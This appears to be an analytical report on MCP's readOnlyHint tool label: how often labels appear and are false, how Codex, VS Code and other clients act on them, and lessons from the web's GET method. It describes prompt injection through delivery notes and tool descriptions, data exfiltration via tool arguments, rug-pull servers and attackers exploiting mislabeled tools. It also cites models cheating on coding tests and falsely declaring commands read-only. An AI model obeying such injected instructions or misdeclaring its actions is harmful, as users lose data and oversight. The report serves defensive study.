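The practice has some merit, at least where the worry is malice. Unless a sandbox confines it, a malicious server on the user's own machine can delete files as soon as it starts, without waiting for a tool call, so distrusting its labels would protect the user from very little. Much the same is true of a remote server that has a credential for the user's data, because its operator can use the credential at any time.

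The defence fails when the server can get data only through the model. MCP recommends that applications show users the inputs to a tool before sending them, so that private data doesn't leak. A remote weather service, for example, has no access to the shop's orders. But if its tool is labelled read-only and the application skips the prompt for that reason, a hijacked model could put customers' addresses in the city field and send them without the employee seeing them. The label might even be accurate, if the service only looks up forecasts and keeps a log.

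The defence also doesn't protect against honest mistakes. Installing a server shows that somebody wanted its tools, not that their author labelled them correctly. If the author wrongly labels `query` as read-only, a model that misreads its task can drop the table without a confirmation prompt, even on a server that everyone involved was right to trust.

### The same hint in the browser

WebMCP, which Google is testing with developers in Chrome, lets a web page offer tools to an AI agent in the browser, so the agent can call a search function instead of clicking through the page. A draft of its specification from Web Machine Learning includes a `readOnlyHint` that defaults to false, as in MCP. *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, a reference page for Puppeteer, which automates browsers, also calls the label a hint and defines it to mean that the tool does not modify any state.

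Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends the label for tools that don't change state, so that the agent can better decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The guide also warns that a read-only tool can reveal private information. For example, it says a site should expose `getFavoriteProducts` only to other sites it would share that data with directly.

Two other hints in the guide cover gaps in MCP's four fields. A site can set `consequentialHint` on high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money. MCP's `destructiveHint` could miss these actions because they only add a record. A site can also set `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return text from users or outside sources, which would suit the shop's delivery notes. Both hints are meant to make an agent more cautious, so it can safely believe them whoever wrote them. But their absence doesn't show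 that a tool is safe, because a dishonest site will leave them out.

A developer who sets `readOnlyHint` is asking for less caution, and a browser has even less information than an MCP application for judging whether to trust the label. Users don't install websites, so an agent may arrive at one from a search result and find tools from a company its user has never heard of. If the site marks its checkout tool as read-only and the agent trusts the label, the agent will place the order without asking.

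## How many tools carry the label, and how often do tools do more than they declare?

A client application can act only on labels that tool authors supply, and relying on them is wise only if nearly all are true. Studies of tens of thousands of tools have found labels on anywhere from about a sixth to three quarters of them. Researchers know much less about whether the labels are true. The closest large study compared tools' code with their written descriptions and found a mismatch in about one tool in nine.

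### Counting the labels

Three studies published between July and September 2026 connected to servers, fetched their tool lists and counted the labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, tried to connect to every server in the official MCP registry that has an internet address. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that run on the user's machine and install from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, took 100 servers from GitHub, ranked by users' stars and screened by hand, to study security flaws.

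| Study | Servers that listed tools | Tools | Tools with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 3,564 | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar | 194 | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Afsar reports the share of tools without a label (58.8%) rather than the share with one. The last row represents 325 tools, which may overstate the number with labels because it includes any tool with an annotations field, and that field can contain only a display title.

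The 74.0% is high largely because of one publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, which supplied 45.0% of the tools. All 44,227 of its tools set all four fields. Its template (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) is the most common combination in the census, covering 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. Among those other tools, the most common state is no label at all, at 47.2%, which leaves 52.8% with a label. That 52.8% is a better guide to what authors usually do, though 74.0% is a fair description of the tools on offer in July 2026.

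These shares count tools that set any of the four fields. The census implies that at least 52.8% of all tools set `readOnlyHint` to true, because that many set it together with `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning when `readOnlyHint` is true. The match with the other 52.8% is a coincidence. Without the largest publisher, the minimum is 26.0%. If an application accepted every label and skipped the prompt for read-only tools, it would skip it for at least a quarter of the remaining tools.

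### Why the counts differ

Trofimov and Novikov could reach only hosted servers, and Afsar only local ones from a single package library, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August 2026. Each study's results are therefore weak evidence about the kind of server the other covered.

Popularity also has an effect, but not a consistent one. Afsar ran the same program on 24 hand-picked servers, some of them official reference servers and others community favourites. On the servers that started, 58.5% of tools had labels, a much higher share than in the random draw. Afsar attributes this to reference servers, which label their tools and are common on hand-picked lists. The GitHub servers were also popular, but they had the fewest labels of all.

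Age may explain some of that. MCP has had labels only since March 2025, and projects with many stars tend to be older. The GitHub team searched a public database of security flaws in February 2026, so its tool lists may also be some months older than the other two sets. Authors who register a server may follow the specification more closely than other authors. Nobody has tested any of these explanations.

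Chance may explain some of the rest, because authors label either all of a server's tools or none. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. The 2,766 tools are therefore closer to 194 independent observations. One server alone has 300 of the tools, more than a tenth of the total. With sampling error, the share of servers with labels could be roughly 30 to 44%. An estimate from 100 servers is less certain.

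All three counts also leave out servers that did not respond. Trofimov and Novikov could not connect to 4,318 of the 9,234 internet addresses they tried. Of Afsar's 400 servers, 150 never started, 53 required a credential to start, and 2 were no longer in the package library. The 53 are probably the more serious omission, because a server that requires a credential usually connects to somebody's account, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

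### What the labels leave out

Because labelling was all-or-nothing on the servers Afsar sampled, a missing label reflects the author's habits, and an application can't learn anything about the tool from it. If the shop connected a server from the unlabelled group, `list_orders` and `delete_orders` would look equally dangerous to the application.

Labels that are present can be nearly as uninformative as missing ones. Among servers with several tools and some labels, 76.7% use more than one combination of the four fields, so many authors (or their software) distinguish between tools. But the distinctions are coarse, since one combination covers 79.4% of the tools on the median labelled server. Trofimov and Novikov do not treat a field's value as the author's considered opinion, because a template can fill it in.

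In the same census, only 3.1% of tools were marked as destructive in a way that counts, and leaving out the largest publisher barely changes the figure. By contrast, Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 source-code repositories in full and found that 319 of 1,519 tools could delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A human check suggests that about 12% of such findings are harmless or reversible, which still leaves nearly a fifth of the tools. The two samples differ, and hosted tools may well be less destructive. But Yao and colleagues also estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server (95% interval 43 to 88%).

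An application that follows MCP's cautious defaults will still ask the user before running an unlabelled tool. The main concern is tools labelled as safer than they are, and counting labels won't identify them.

### Descriptions against code

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues, a separate team from the one that counted labels on GitHub, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They checked whether each tool's code matched its description, which they define as everything the model can see about the tool's purpose, including its name, input format and accompanying text. They did not examine `readOnlyHint`.

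About 2,170 tools had no description, which left 17,030 usable pairs of description and code. Some descriptions are probably missing because the Python library can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function. An author who writes no comment then publishes a tool with no description, perhaps without noticing.

For each tool, the team's program, DCIChecker, collects the main function, the project functions it calls (up to three calls deep), and any sensitive operations such as web requests or file changes. It never runs the code. It sends this material to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two separate questions: whether the description is consistent with the code, and whether it is inconsistent. If the two answers disagree, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

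Asking the model both questions makes its results much more reliable. On a set of 400 real pairs that the researchers checked by hand, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked only about consistency. When asked only about inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. With both questions and the tie-breaker, 96.00% of the mismatches it reported were real (its precision), and it found 97.46% of the real ones (its recall).

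The recall figure is too high for the study as a whole. The checker had passed half of the 400 test pairs as consistent, but it passed 89% of all pairs. Of those 200 test pairs, it had wrongly passed 5, or 2.5%. At that rate, it missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 pairs it passed overall, which puts its recall in the full set nearer 83%. This estimate is based on only five pairs, so the number missed could easily be off by a factor of two.

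The checker reported 1,907 mismatches, or 11.20% of the usable pairs, across 775 servers (35.00% of the total). Allowing for misses and false alarms, the true share of mismatched pairs is probably about 13%. Most mismatches did not involve hidden writes. Three quarters were about the tool's purpose, and the most common kind, at 35.40%, was a tool whose description claimed more than its code did. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. An agent that called it would get a useless answer, but no data would change.

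The remaining 24.8% were undeclared side effects, meaning the tool changed stored data or settings, used computing resources heavily, or sent sensitive data somewhere its description does not mention.

Two of the real cases bear directly on read-only promises. According to its description, one tool executes SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries. Its code runs any SQL it receives without checking it, then commits the result, which makes any change permanent. It is like the shop's `query` tool, except that its description includes the word "safely". The other tool is described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions so that any user of the machine can run it. That tool is clearly not read-only, but someone who approved saving the file did not approve the permission change.

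### What a description mismatch says about labels

A tool can have a mismatched description without a false read-only label, and vice versa. The weather tool could accurately be labeled read-only, since the exchange rate lookup it performs changes nothing. A tool described as "run any SQL statement" has an accurate description and would pass the checker, even if its author had wrongly set `readOnlyHint` to true.

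The two faults also cause harm at different points. If the salaries tool has no label, a cautious application will still ask the employee to approve the call despite the word "safely", but that word may persuade her to agree.

The 11.20% figure is evidence of how carefully tool authors describe their tools. The same people write the descriptions and the read-only labels, usually with no one checking, and they get a fair number of descriptions wrong. They are probably not much more careful with the labels, which many of them leave out. But the figure doesn't estimate how many read-only labels are false, or set an upper or lower limit on that number.

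An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README files and other project documents, and found substantial mismatches in 1,393 of them. In a case closer to a broken read-only promise, the documents for the server zerops-mcp offer read-only access to GitHub, but its code includes a function, `updateUser`, that modifies user information. The study's method covers every function in a project, including any that the server doesn't offer as a tool, so an agent might have no way to call `updateUser`.

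Their program also found only 90 of 197 mismatches when Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published account and ran it on their own hand-checked pairs. DCIChecker found 192. The rebuilt program mainly looked for behaviour that the documents leave out, so it missed many of the tools whose documents describe more than the tools do.

### The odds in one session

Suppose the shop's employee works with 30 tools connected. The side-effect figures give a rough idea of her chance of having at least one that does something its description leaves out. Of the 1,907 mismatches, 24.8% is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of the usable pairs. If such tools were spread independently, each of hers would have a 97.2% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one that isn't would be:

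1 − 0.972³⁰ ≈ 0.57

That 57% is too high because tools come bundled in servers, and a small share of servers has most of the mismatches. The figures from Shi and colleagues imply that 427 servers had exactly one mismatch, 165 had two, and 183 had three or more, with an average of more than six each. Those 183 are 8.27% of the servers and account for 60.30% of the mismatches. Mismatches on the same server also tend to be of the same kind, probably because one author used the same habits and templates.

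The estimate is lower when calculated by server instead of by tool. Affected servers have about 2.5 mismatches each. If undeclared side effects are clustered to the same degree, the 473 tools are on about 190 servers, just under 9% of the total. The average server in the study had about nine tools, so the employee's 30 tools would come from three or four servers. The chance that she has connected at least one affected server is then about 24% with three servers and 30% with four, roughly half the first answer. This is still a rough estimate, because it treats servers as equal in size and assumes that she picks them at random.

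Li and colleagues found that the worst mismatches largely disappear among very popular servers, although some widely used ones still don't fully match their documentation. An employee who sticks to well-known servers should therefore do better than 24%, while one who uses many obscure ones may do worse.

Not every undeclared effect is a write. One tool in the study is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside company. This is a serious breach of privacy, but it leaves the employee's files unchanged. Another tool is described as returning the text of a document, but it also saves working files to disk. The researchers class this as excessive use of resources, and few people would say it breaks a read-only promise.

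However, the researchers filed each mismatch under a single main type, even when it had several. All three of their published examples of an undisclosed change of state, including the salaries tool, are also mismatches of function, so some hidden writes may be counted in the 75.2% and not in the 473. The share of tools with hidden writes is unknown, but 57% looks too high as the chance of meeting one in a session of this size.

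### Testing the label itself

No published study seems to have run tools that carry `readOnlyHint` and recorded whether anything changed. The nearest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who read the source code of destructive tools and found that some are labeled read-only or non-destructive. An application that trusted such labels would miss about 5% of the tools their search had flagged. That figure combines the two labels, and some of those tools may only send messages, which a tool's author can reasonably call non-destructive. The number of false read-only labels could therefore be much smaller.

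A technique for testing declarations directly exists in another setting. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that must declare the purpose of each shell command before running it, choosing from seven types, three of which are read-only. The software records every file in the project before and after the command. If a command declared as read-only has changed a file, the declaration was false. This comparison found a false declaration in 3 of 49 runs where a model had cheated on a programming test. Most of the cheating was done with file-editing tools, for which the software assigns the type, so the model made no declaration to check.

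The model made those declarations, one command at a time, so they don't measure how accurately tool authors label their tools. But the same before-and-after comparison would work on a tool that carries a read-only label and runs on the tester's own machine. The test would need many different inputs, because a tool like `query` passes whenever the input is a SELECT statement.

The method Bobadilla and colleagues used would not work unchanged on hosted servers. They cut off network access so that every lasting effect occurred where they could observe it, but a hosted tool acts on someone else's computer. To test one, a researcher would need an account on the service containing disposable data and a way to inspect that account without going through the server being tested.

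## What happens when the label is wrong or the server lies?

A false read-only label is much more dangerous than a missing one. A missing label on `list_orders` makes the employee click to approve a harmless call, but a false one on `query` allows `DROP TABLE` to run without the employee's approval.

Treating a read-only tool as a write tool is the less harmful error, and it also tends to get fixed. ChatGPT's developer mode showed all the tools on Nick Taylor's MCP server as write tools, although they only fetch data from the blogging site dev.to. Taylor explains in *Quick Fix* that he had not set the labels, and that adding them solved the problem. He found the error because ChatGPT displayed it. When a write tool is treated as read-only, the only symptom is that a confirmation prompt doesn't appear, which nobody is likely to notice until something goes missing.

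Suppose that answering a prompt takes the employee five seconds and restoring a lost table takes an eight-hour day (both figures are invented). If she catches every bad call, prompting saves time overall once more than one call in 5,760 would destroy a table. If she approves half of the bad calls, the threshold is one in 2,880. A tool that accepts any SQL from a model that reads customers' notes could plausibly exceed that rate. `list_orders` never would, and needless prompts also teach people to click without reading.

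### What a false label switches off

Skipping the prompt is the most common use of the label, but a client application can rely on it in other ways. Codex runs tools labelled read-only at the same time and runs writes one after another. *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) gives an example of three 500-millisecond lookups and one 200-millisecond write. The four calls take 1,700 milliseconds when run one at a time and about 700 when the lookups overlap.

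Reads can safely overlap because they can't interfere with each other, but overlapping writes can interfere. Suppose the shop has a tool called `check_stock`, which looks up how many of an item are left and also puts one on hold for the customer. Its author thinks of it as a lookup and labels it read-only. If the agent makes two calls at once, both may read a stock of 10 and write back 9. The shop has promised two items but recorded one. Both calls succeed, so no error message points to the label.

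A write tool falsely labeled read-only can also get into a session that is supposed to have no write tools. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that leaves write tools off the server's list, as Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* describes. The server uses the label to decide which tools to leave off. About 17% of users turn this mode on, according to the Model Context Protocol post. These users presumably care most about preventing writes, and they may supervise the session less because the mode is on.

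Security advisories treat this kind of reliance as a flaw in the client. GitLab's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. One of OpenClaw's client programs could approve calls automatically based on untrusted metadata and loose rules about tool names, so a malicious call could pass as a read and avoid the prompt. The advisory rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in February 2026. The program used a protocol other than MCP, but an MCP application that accepts every label has the same weakness.

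### Honest mistakes

Some developers label a tool read-only despite a side effect because the effect falls outside the system they are thinking about. GitHub's server had a tool called `enable_toolset`, which let an agent switch on more groups of GitHub tools during a session. In an older version of the code, which the server directory Glama reproduces, the tool has a read-only label and a comment that it doesn't modify GitHub data, "so no need to show a warning".

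That was true of GitHub's data, but the call changed what the agent could do. According to another comment in the code, the call affected the server's global list of tools, so an agent could have gained write tools without a prompt to the user. An application that checked each new tool's own label would still have asked before the first write, so the mistake was probably minor. It would have mattered more to a user who had reviewed a short list of tools, decided they were harmless, and stopped paying attention.

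Labels also go out of date. An author might correctly label a `get_messages` tool as read-only, then a year later make it mark each message as read. Nothing in MCP prompts the author to revisit the label. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes a related problem in its draft list for MCP. MCP Directory's *MCP Security 2026* summarises the problem as a server that starts with read-only access and gradually gains the power to write and delete, while nobody reconfirms its permissions.

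Some labels come from a framework rather than the tool's developer. ToolUniverse, a tool framework from a Harvard laboratory, sets `readOnlyHint` to true unless a developer overrides it, as Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* shows. This default is sensible for a collection made up largely of database lookups, but it reverses MCP's default, so a tool whose developer forgets about labels is marked read-only whatever it does. PraisonAI, another framework, infers labels from words in a tool's name, so `config.set` counts as safe to repeat. Names can mislead, as `check_stock` shows, though they are a reasonable starting point.

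### Tools too general for one label

For some tools, such as the shop's `query`, no label is accurate for every call. Upstash, which hosts Redis databases, says it offers a server with two tools, one of which runs any Redis command. Gateways are broader still. Composio's *How to integrate GitHub MCP with Kimi Code* advertises access to more than 1,000 applications through one MCP address. If a gateway provides all of that access through a single tool that takes the name of an action as an argument, one label has to cover both reading a calendar and deleting a code repository.

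Such tools should have `readOnlyHint` set to false. But the employee then gets a prompt for every SELECT, which gives the author a reason to set it to true. That value is accurate for most calls and makes the product more pleasant to use.

MongoDB's official MCP server has had trouble with this. In MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of rows, the `aggregate` command passes data through a series of stages that can filter, group or sort it. Nearly all stages only read data, but `$out` and `$merge` save the result in a collection, MongoDB's equivalent of a table. `$out` also replaces whatever the collection already held.

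In *The aggregate tool is not permission-bound*, an entry in MongoDB's issue tracker, Kevin Mas Ruiz points out that a user could inadvertently delete data or export it to Amazon's cloud, because one tool handled both reading and writing and had no destructive or open-world label. He proposed splitting it into a reading tool with the two writing stages disabled and a second tool that allowed them and was marked as destructive. Another entry, *Potential Write operations in Read Mode*, records that these stages worked even when an operator had put the whole server into read-only mode.

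MongoDB fixed the second problem and closed the first entry without splitting the tool. In the code on Glama's *aggregate* page, a server check rejects `$out` and `$merge` only if the operator has turned on read-only mode or disabled write operations. The tool is classed as "read" either way, and code on another Glama page sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false for that class.

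If the operator has capped the number of results, a write using `$out` or `$merge` should fail, because the server adds a stage to the end of the series and MongoDB accepts those two only in last place. Nothing in the code suggests that anyone intended this as a safeguard. Whether the label is true therefore depends on several settings that the client application can't see.

Splitting the tool, as Mas Ruiz proposed, is the cleanest remedy because each half can then have an accurate label. But the author must be able to separate reads from writes reliably, which is easy with two named stages and much harder with SQL. StackOne, which sells connectors to business software, has its developers declare whether each action reads, writes, deletes, searches or executes, and computes the labels from that. This prevents contradictory labels, but developers can still set labels by hand for actions that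 no single effect describes.

### What happened when the web trusted GET

The web has relied on read-only declarations since long before MCP existed. Each request to a website names a method, such as GET, which fetches a page, or POST, which submits data such as a completed form. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), classes GET as one of the safe, or read-only, methods.

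Under the standard, a site's owner has to make sure that a GET request doesn't trigger an action such as a deletion, and browsers should tell users about an unsafe request before sending it. Browsers may send safe requests freely.

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before anyone clicked them. Users of Basecamp and Backpack, two web applications from 37signals, then complained of deleted accounts. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of tracing the deletions to it. Some links in the two applications deleted things, and the accelerator had followed them.

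Two safeguards had failed. The 37signals web pages contained a script that asked "Are you sure?" when a user clicked a delete link, but the prompt worked only if the client ran the script. The accelerator ignored it, as Jason Fried of 37signals complained in a post that Gruber (2005) quotes. Google's own safeguard was to skip any address containing a question mark, because links that change data usually have one. This rule didn't protect sites that wrote their addresses differently, and Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, conceded to Hicks that the assumption might be wrong.

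Developers argued about who was to blame. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals demanded that Google withdraw the program, and many commenters replied that his company had ignored the standard. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) at first defended the delete links. The standard at the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, which allows exceptions, and he thought links behind a login were a fair one. He changed his mind after readers pointed out that a malicious page could make a logged-in user's browser request the same links. By the next day Backpack had switched to POST, Hansson wrote in *Google: Recall, Developers: Improve*, though he maintained that developers had had reasons for using GET.

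The critics were right about the standard, but being right didn't restore anyone's account.

Logins had kept the fault hidden. Years earlier, Google's crawler had wiped out a small website that had a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of every page, according to ImperialViolet (2005), a Google employee's blog. Developers responded by putting such links behind login pages, where crawlers couldn't reach them. The accelerator could reach them because it ran alongside the user's browser. Bicking (2005) describes it as doing what bots had always done while pretending to be the user. AI agents also work with the user's access, so they can reach tools whose labels nobody had reason to check while only people used them.

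MCP has a safer default than the web had in 2005. An ordinary link sends a GET request, which HTTP defines as safe, so a developer who used one for a delete action declared that action safe without thinking about it. If an MCP author doesn't label a tool, the client application should assume that the tool can make destructive changes. Frameworks that label tools read-only by default lose this advantage.

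HTTP has had a problem like the one with `query`. Long searches fit badly into a GET request, so developers often send them by POST, and nothing in the request then shows that it is only a search. Theissen, in a comment on a draft standard, notes that this limitation applies to POST, not GET. The draft, from the IETF, which publishes the HTTP standard, adds a method named QUERY for these searches. This separates a safe operation from a general one by giving it its own name, much as Mas Ruiz wanted to do with `aggregate`. But no method name can stop a server from deleting something when it receives a QUERY.

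### A dishonest server

A malicious operator can label a tool falsely, but often does not need to. A server on the user's own machine can do damage as soon as it starts, and the client application must start it before requesting the list of tools and their labels.

Users may not realise they have started such a server. According to HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, the security firm Adversa AI found in May 2026 that Claude Code and three other coding agents started the MCP servers defined in a project's files when someone opened the project's folder. A developer who downloads a stranger's code and opens the folder just to read it could therefore start the stranger's server.

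The operator of a remote server that holds a credential for the user's data can also use that credential without a tool call. If the shop gave an outside company's server a database role that can write, the operator could delete the orders table at any time, even if the label on `query` was accurate.

Outsiders can also abuse a credential held by an honest operator. Many servers store their users' Gmail or GitHub tokens in plain text or in memory, so one break-in exposes them all, according to Composio's *MCP Vulnerabilities Every Developer Should Know* (Composio sells a managed alternative). Attackers can sometimes use a credential without stealing it. GitLab's *GHSA-p7w7-4929-vpj5* (2026) reports that when one version of a server for the monitoring service Dynatrace ran in HTTP mode, anyone who could reach it over the network could call its tools, and the calls ran under the victim's credentials.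 Labels can't help here because only client applications act on them, and the attacker doesn't use one.

The third possibility is a server that behaves well until the user has approved it. This is commonly called a "rug pull", and HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* applies the term to remote servers that change their tools or descriptions after deployment. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol gives client applications no built-in way to verify that a tool has not changed since the user authorised it. In one of its scenarios, a security team audits and approves a server. Weeks later, an attacker takes over the server and rewrites the description of its `read_file` tool so that the model sends out secret keys.

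An application could detect that change by comparing the new definition with a saved copy of the approved one, but it couldn't detect a change to the code behind an unchanged definition. *MCP-38* gives the example of a server that loads its main functions from an outside address each time it runs. Someone who replaces the file at that address can make a read-only tool delete data without changing its name, description or label. A hosted server's operator can do this even more easily, since the user never sees the code.

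Approval can also carry over to changes that nobody reviewed. HOL describes a flaw that Check Point Research disclosed in 2025, in which a team member approved a project's MCP configuration file once and the software then trusted every later edit to it. An attacker who could edit the project could submit a harmless configuration, wait for approval, and then replace the server's start command with their own.

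Shi and colleagues advise client applications to disable a tool, or fall back on a safer one, when it doesn't behave as declared. This works for honest mistakes, which tend to recur and so give the application a chance to notice them, but it is less useful against an operator who needs to misbehave only once.

### Whom the label can stop

The read-only label is useful when the server is honest but the model is unreliable. A customer who hijacks the model through a delivery note can make it call `delete_orders`, but he can't edit the tool list, which came from the shop's own server. The client application therefore still holds the call for the employee's approval. It also holds the call if the model has misread its task.

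An honest server's labels can help even when another connected server is malicious. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* demonstrates that a malicious server can steer the model without anyone calling its tools, because tool descriptions enter the model's input as soon as the application connects. If the steered model then tries to delete orders through the shop's honest server, the employee still gets her prompt because that server's labels are accurate. The malicious server's own labels give her no such protection, because the attacker wrote them.

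An honest labeling mistake becomes more dangerous when an attacker is involved. In normal use, an agent may never send `$out` through MongoDB's `aggregate` tool, so the wrong label may do no harm for years. But the server's code is public, and an attacker can search it for a tool that writes despite its read-only label, then plant an instruction telling the agent to call that tool. The write then runs without the approval prompt it should have triggered.

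## What do client applications do with the label, and why do some treat it as advice?

A false read-only label is harmful mainly when a client application acts on it, and fewer applications do so than one might expect. VS Code and Codex skip the approval prompt for tools labelled read-only. Some other products use the label to arrange a menu or to decide which calls can run at the same time. Most of the popular open-source applications have no approval prompt to skip.

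### Codex

OpenAI's Codex has the most detailed rules. Yao and colleagues worked out from its source code that the command-line version prompts the user before running an MCP tool unless its labels mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. The shop's `list_orders` qualifies because it is labelled non-destructive and read-only. A tool that adds notes to a local database could qualify as non-destructive and closed, so Codex would run it without prompting the user even though it writes data.

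In July 2026 OpenAI added a stricter "writes" mode to Codex. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that in this mode Codex skips the prompt only for tools labelled read-only and asks about all others, including unlabelled ones. Codex also stops offering to remember an approval, so an employee who approves `query` for a harmless SELECT will get a new prompt for the next statement.

Vaughan also has a table that lists unlabelled tools as running without a prompt in the ordinary "auto" mode, which conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found. Yao and colleagues are probably right because they traced the code, though the two accounts may describe different versions.

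According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This is more cautious than MCP's schema requires, and it means that users still get an approval prompt when a careless author sets both fields to true.

Codex's writes mode doesn't check whether a label is true. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026) warns that "MCP annotations are hints, not guarantees" and that the mode is only as secure as the user's vetting of servers. A false label can also bypass a second safeguard. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer model, which checks for destructive actions and data theft, but the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval. If `query` is falsely labeled read-only, neither the employee nor the reviewer sees `DROP TABLE` before it runs.

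Some settings use labels only to add restrictions. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists switches that block any connected-app tool labelled destructive or open-world. A server can't loosen restrictions by setting those labels, but an unlabelled `delete_orders` tool may stay available. Blocking a tool by name avoids this problem. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample settings file, blocks a Google Drive file-deletion tool this way.

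OpenAI's *Config basics* says that an organisation can also forbid the setting under which Codex never asks for approval. Vaughan writes that this setting covers shell commands and file edits, and that MCP tools have a separate one, so forbidding it may not be enough to change how Codex treats labels.

### VS Code

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also skips the prompt for MCP tools labelled read-only, though it prompts before ordinary MCP calls. Yao and colleagues found this exemption in the source code, but users could easily be unaware of it. The guide *Manage approvals and permissions* doesn't mention the read-only label. It describes three permission levels for sessions with Copilot, VS Code's coding agent. The default uses the user's own approval settings, the second has a language model judge each call, and the third runs everything without asking.

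There is little basis for trusting those labels. VS Code asks the user to confirm that they trust a server before it first starts and again if its configuration changes, but not if the user starts the server directly from the configuration file. Either way, a single decision about the server covers every label on it.

VS Code also skips the prompt for servers that run in a sandbox, "because they run in a controlled environment". A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the server can reach. But if the shop's server needs to reach the orders database, the sandbox has to allow that connection, and the server can send a `DROP TABLE` over it.

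VS Code separates permission to run a tool from permission to show its result to the model. An employee can let `list_orders` run without approval and still review each result before the model sees it. This gives her a chance to spot a delivery note containing malicious instructions, a danger the label doesn't cover, though few people will want to read every result.

Administrators can override the defaults. An organisation can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, but VS Code warns in its security guide that a person won't necessarily confirm each call in Copilot sessions. The organisation can also disable the level at which everything runs without confirmation. Claude and Codex can run inside VS Code but can't enforce Copilot's managed controls, so VS Code disables both agents when those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

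Applications also run their own checks on whether shell commands are harmless. These checks have had flaws, which is why VS Code calls its version "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

### Claude, ChatGPT and Harness

Claude Code uses the label for scheduling. It runs calls to read-only tools in parallel and other calls one at a time, much as Codex does. The evidence on how the claude.ai website handles approvals is weaker. A user in *MCP plugin*, a GitHub discussion about the publishing system Payload, writes that claude.ai groups tools by their labels and uses the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. The user is probably right about the grouping, which is visible on screen, but the rule for confirmations is harder for an outsider to establish.

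In ChatGPT's developer mode, the label at least affects how the application lists a tool, as Taylor found with his unlabelled lookups. Such displays are useful but were apparently rare in early 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol post of that March, no MCP client let users filter tools by label or showed labels in approval prompts. An employee deciding whether to approve `query` would not have seen what its author had declared.

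Harness, a software-delivery platform, does not rely on how clients treat labels. Its *Approvals and safety* explains that the Harness MCP server asks the user to confirm every write and stops if it can't get an answer. The server sends this request through the client application. Cursor and VS Code support such requests, but Claude Desktop does not yet, so writes from Claude Desktop should fail.

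That inconveniences Claude Desktop users, but it is the right way for the check to fail. Another drawback is that users whose application also prompts may have to approve the same write twice, because the server can't detect whether the application has already asked.

### Why deployers call labels advice

The March post, which credits discussions with people from GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, is close to a shared position among the companies that build these products. It advises application developers to treat labels from untrusted servers as information for the user interface but to "keep your actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls".

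Some clients treat the label as advice for the same reasons the maintainers call it a hint. A label comes with no proof, and "an untrusted server can lie". The maintainers also write that "`search_emails` isn't safe or dangerous on its own", because its safety depends on the other tools in the session, which even a true label leaves out.

Deployers also think they have better controls, such as network rules and sandboxes. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprise customers want more labels than MCP has.

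This last argument is weaker for the shop's employee, because she uses a chat program connected to a remote server, and no sandbox on her machine can protect a database that runs elsewhere. If the administrator has issued a credential that can write, the label may be the only information the application has for deciding whether to interrupt her.

Calling labels advice also doesn't settle what an application should do when it disregards them. It could ask the user about every call or about none, but only asking about every call protects the orders table.

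### What applications do by default

Yao and colleagues examined this in 41 open-source products: 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents. They favoured those with the most GitHub stars in each category. An AI coding agent traced an ordinary MCP call through each product's source code, under default settings. A second agent, from a different company, independently traced the call in 20 of the products and reached the same result every time. The researchers also ran seven of the products, and the only discrepancy was that one release lacked a feature present in the source code.

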